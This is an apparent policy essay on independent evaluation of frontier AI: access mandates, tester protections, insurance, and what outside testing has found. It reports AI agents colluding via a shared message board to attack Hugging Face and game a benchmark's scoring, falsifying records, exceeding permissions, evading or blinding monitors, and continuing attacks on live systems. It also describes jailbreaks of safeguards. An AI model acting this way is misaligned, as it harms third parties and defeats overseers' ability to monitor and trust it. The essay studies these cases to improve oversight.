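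Even so, a legal right of access would change an evaluator's position considerably. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to speak to the company's staff, whereas an auditor under the FRONTIER Act could require access to any personnel "reasonably necessary" for its work. Developers could still make auditors read documents on company premises or forbid them to take notes. A verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. A very large developer that wrongly refused a request could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

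The Code of Practice gives evaluators a weaker guarantee. Signatories must provide adequate access and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside testers have often had only a few days. But if a company provides too little access or time, only the AI Office can enforce the requirement, not the evaluator.

### Arguments for and against mandates

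The main argument for a mandate is that a developer can withdraw voluntary access. It is most likely to do so when an evaluator has found something embarrassing or when a rival is about to release a better model, which is also when outside scrutiny matters most. A mandate would also ease evaluators' fear of losing access, though not if the developer could replace them the following year.

Mandates also stop careful companies from losing business to rivals that skip evaluations. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. This makes it risky to wait for perfect methods, but it also means early audits may miss more.

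Opponents worry that a law will require judgements that evaluators can't yet make. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of damage and experts put the chance of that between 0.01% and 1%. The expected damage is then between $10 million and $1 billion. If the expected benefits are $500 million, the model passes at the low estimate and fails at the high one, and no existing test can show which estimate is right.

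Another worry is that audits will become mere paperwork. According to Boeing and the FAA, the 737 MAX complied with its regulations, yet it crashed twice. Fixed checklists could also go out of date quickly, as could any testing method that Congress wrote into law. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who opposes a proposed three-year federal ban on some state AI rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

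There may also be too few qualified auditors. If six developers each released two models a year, and each model needed the 40 to 400 person-months of in-depth testing that Stein and colleagues' experts estimated, testing would occupy 40 to 400 specialists full-time. The Illinois audits are more feasible because checking whether a developer follows its framework takes fewer people than fully examining every model. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by starting the verification duty no earlier than a year after the government licenses a verifier with capacity for a client. This avoids an impossible deadline, but slow licensing would postpone the duty indefinitely.

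These objections are strongest against laws that prescribe a particular test or require a firm verdict on safety. They apply much less to a right of access, a duty to report what the evaluator could and couldn't see, and a ban on punishing the evaluator for the result. Lawmakers could enact these measures now and leave the methods to a body that can revise them. Democratic representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, though that agreement may break down over who chooses the auditor.

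### Legal protection for independent testers

Many researchers test released models without any arrangement with the developer. Their tests often break the developer's terms of service, for example by getting round safeguards, so the developer can close their accounts or sue them. They may also be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It is also unclear whether testing a model for, say, racial bias counts as security research.

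In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on responsible disclosure and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The promise not to suspend accounts matters because a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the study, even if no lawsuit follows.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their systemic-risk models, except those that qualify as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who avoid harming users or the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is better protection than most evaluators get from a private contract, although companies set the criteria for who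 qualifies.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers but not these independent researchers. A separate bill by Representative Deborah Ross would support voluntary reporting of AI flaws, according to Crowell & Moring. Researchers would be more likely to report flaws this way if the law also protected them when they disclosed how they had found them.

Some tests need an exemption from criminal law. For example, checking whether a model will produce sexual images of children could itself produce illegal material. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised testers to make such checks. Such an exemption has to be narrow, because a general "research" defence would also help offenders.

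### Insurance and procurement

Insurers can encourage evaluations even where no law requires them. If an insurer charges developers less after a good independent evaluation, developers have a financial reason to commission one. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer uses peer-review ratings in this way. Insurers also have a reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

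Insurance gives developers little incentive to evaluate catastrophic risks. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $5 million, so the premium would reflect a twentieth of the risk. Insurers also have almost no past AI catastrophes on which to base prices, and in 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve evaluation of ordinary failures, such as an AI agent leaking customer data, than of the gravest risks. A law requiring developers to carry more cover would increase the incentive only if insurers were willing to sell that cover.

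Governments can also require an independent evaluation before they buy a model. The American government's FedRAMP programme already uses independent assessors this way for cloud services. A purchasing rule can take effect faster than a new law and specify the access an evaluator must have. But it covers only what the government buys, so a model that a developer used only internally could go unevaluated. A developer with many private customers could also avoid the rule by giving up the government's business.

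Purchasing rules may matter most to states if Congress overrides their AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say the bill would preserve state rules on procurement. Illinois might therefore lose the power to require audits of all large developers but still be able to refuse to buy from those that had not been audited.

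## What outside evaluations have found, missed and caused

Lawmakers who want to make outside evaluation compulsory can look at about two years of results from voluntary testing. Testers have found weaknesses in safeguards, which developers then fixed, and errors in developers' arguments that their models are safe. The testing did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and several of that year's worst accidents happened during tests.

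### Flaws that government testers reported

The clearest benefits have come from tests of safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and other software for its user, and CAISI kept testing it after release. OpenAI reported that September that CAISI had found two security flaws, which the company's engineers at first thought other protections would keep anyone from exploiting. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of misleading the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

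UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models that don't refuse requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded with software fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and further training of its filters. Anthropic let both institutes test the filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. The institutes found several flaws, including a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it responded to the jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

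These accounts come from the companies, which gain nothing by inventing flaws. The accounts are therefore good evidence that the testers found real flaws, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked.

Government tests of model capabilities have had less visible effects. In the first joint American and British evaluation, in 2024, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but sometimes outperformed them when it had specialised software. When jailbroken, it also gave "answers that should have been prevented". By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of UK AISI's expert-level challenges. The two sets of tasks may not be strictly comparable,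 but differences between them can't easily explain such a large change.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but the public record doesn't show how much UK AISI's results influenced that decision. Anthropic also had its own tests of the model's hacking abilities.

### METR's assessment of internal AI agents

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It combined six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with confidential information on how the companies used and monitored their agents. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or escaping from a restricted environment.

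METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company prioritised shutting it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

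It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The summary calls the work the most rigorous assessment of its kind, but it is addressed to METR's supporters, which is a reason to discount the praise. The prediction held up well, though, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents were cooperating without permission two months later. The summary mentions no changes the four companies made in response to the assessment.

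### Stress tests of monitoring

Two other METR exercises tested whether companies would notice an agent misbehaving. In the first, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, acting as a hostile AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic's monitors can normally read a model's reasoning, and METR judged that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. Evading them would therefore be very hard for current models, as long as the models still plan in readable text.

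The second exercise was the three-week review by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex programming agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify the patches.

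These exercises are the closest thing so far to first findings from embedded evaluators. As of early November, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes nothing from the team that moved into Anthropic's offices in October.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also checked the reasoning in Anthropic's own risk reports. Its review in May found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review probably led to a better argument about a model already on the market.

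How much a review can find depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is useful only if Anthropic recognises when its models reach it, so this disagreement is more serious than one about wording.

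Some of the evidence METR gathered at Anthropic that autumn came from informal polls and interviews. In them, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR itself had warned in May that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to METR's November findings by promising new safety measures and the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

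SecureBio has begun similar work on biological risk. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report before starting on the August one, NDTV reports.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the July attack during six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the most detailed outside account of any AI incident.

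OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

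Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't rely on this, because they expected the scoring system to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the test apparently didn't check this. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that could be traced to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their instructions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The investigators found only small trials, but they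 couldn't rule out better-hidden falsifications.

The investigation improved as OpenAI provided more data. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported the gaps, and on the third visit received 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete this larger set was, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they would have had to rely on the much smaller set that OpenAI selected.

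The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents analyse them using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the attackers. The analysing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Their main facts rest partly on counts and on messages they could trace, while their account of the motives of the agents under investigation depends more on examples the AI selected.

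OpenAI took the main model involved out of use after the incident and drew on the findings for its own report. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the planned repairs were adequate, so it explains what the agents did much better than how to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. Tom's Guide reports that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the arrangements used for ChatGPT customers.

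### Whether outside tests could have caught it

About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-deployment tests would have missed them. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo therefore argues that testers should examine models during training.

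The dates support him. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI says one of its models gained administrator access to the shared software store for the first time on the same day. An evaluator who had just finished testing Sol for release would not have seen that event.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. In a trial with 10 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

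1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. If the agents can also communicate, a single success is enough for all of them. A conventional test gives each agent its own task and isolates it from the others, so it measures neither effect.

Apollo's argument is less complete for the remaining 5% of the attackers, which ran on Sol, a model that outsiders had tested. A test that gave many copies of Sol impossible tasks and a way to communicate might have revealed that they would cooperate to cheat. METR had reported in May that agents overstepped their permissions when tasks were hard, but evaluators had not tested how far such agents would go together. Many pre-release tests don't look for this kind of behaviour. METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and explicitly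 excludes its alignment.

An embedded evaluator would have had a better chance. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that its models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, so training records contained a warning two months before the attack. It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI recognised the warning at the time. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can, but argues that a specialist group could compare signs of hidden scheming across several companies, which no single developer can do. To stop the attack, an evaluator who noticed the boards would also have had to persuade OpenAI to close the gap in the software store or postpone the test.

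### Tests that reached real companies

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, but other accidents happened in tests that involved an outside organisation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had reached real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, a contractor called Irregular operated the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after it recognised that it had probably reached a live system.

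Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to report the activity, because two of the three had not noticed it, according to the blog onyxdigital. Meta made its own disclosure after Anthropic's.

UK AISI also had an accident during a cyber test, when an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The agent disguised its traffic to get around a website's restrictions, which alerted the institute's security staff, who contained the problem within an hour. The institute acknowledged that its general network monitoring had caught the agent, and that dedicated monitoring of the test could have detected it sooner.

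### Who should contain a test

In the Anthropic accidents, Irregular controlled the network, while Anthropic wrote the instructions and had switched off its usual filters and monitoring, as testers of dangerous abilities often must. Without those protections, Anthropic relied mainly on Irregular's isolation of the environment to keep the models away from real systems.

A contract could make one named party responsible for isolating the test environment and require the other to check it. Before each batch of runs, the operator would try to reach the internet from inside the environment. The developer would then try through the model's own tools, and would tell the model that it was offline only after both attempts had failed. A model wrongly told that it is offline has a reason to treat a real company as part of the test. Someone with authority to stop the test should watch it live, and both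 parties should agree beforehand who will warn any outside organisation the model reaches.

Clear responsibility doesn't guarantee containment. UK AISI was solely responsible for its own test, and its agent still got out of bounds. AISI's advantage was that it responded quickly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that tighter security alone won't prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face as agents become more capable.

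Benchmark developers also play a part in this. ExploitGym included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to know whether a software flaw can be exploited. But those tasks gave agents a strong reason to cheat. Developers could reduce the danger by removing tasks that no one has shown to be solvable, or by giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

### Limits of the record

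Most published evaluations cover models from companies that agreed to them. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three on Chinese models without company involvement. xAI has also given METR access, but none of the reports covers an xAI model. There may be an innocent reason, such as METR using the access only for research. Still, readers can't use this list to compare developers that welcome scrutiny with those that avoid it.

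Some tests never take place because they cost too much. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, to measure responsibly whether models can exploit them. If nobody has published a warning about a capability like this, it may only be because nobody could afford to test for it.

There is also no comparison group. Nobody knows which flaws a company's own staff would have found a week later, or how much more carefully developers prepare a model when they expect outsiders to test it. Developers could help answer the first question by having internal and outside teams search the same system separately and publishing how far their findings overlap. If the internal team finds *a* flaws, the outside team finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

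*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose the internal team finds 40 flaws and the outsiders find 20, including 10 that the internal team also found. The estimated total, based on this overlap, is 80. Together the teams have found 50 different flaws, 10 of which only the outsiders found, and about 30 remain undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. A company could still publish these numbers to show what outside testing adds, without describing any of the vulnerabilities.

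The effect of outside evaluations on releases is the hardest to establish. Developers have repaired safeguards, patched monitoring systems and revised reports after outside findings, but none of these findings has been shown to have stopped or delayed a release. That could mean that the models were safe enough to release after repairs, that testers had too little time or influence, or that companies changed their plans without saying why. A developer could make it easier to judge the influence of outside tests by recording its planned release date and conditions for release before a test begins, then publishing any changes and the reasons for them.
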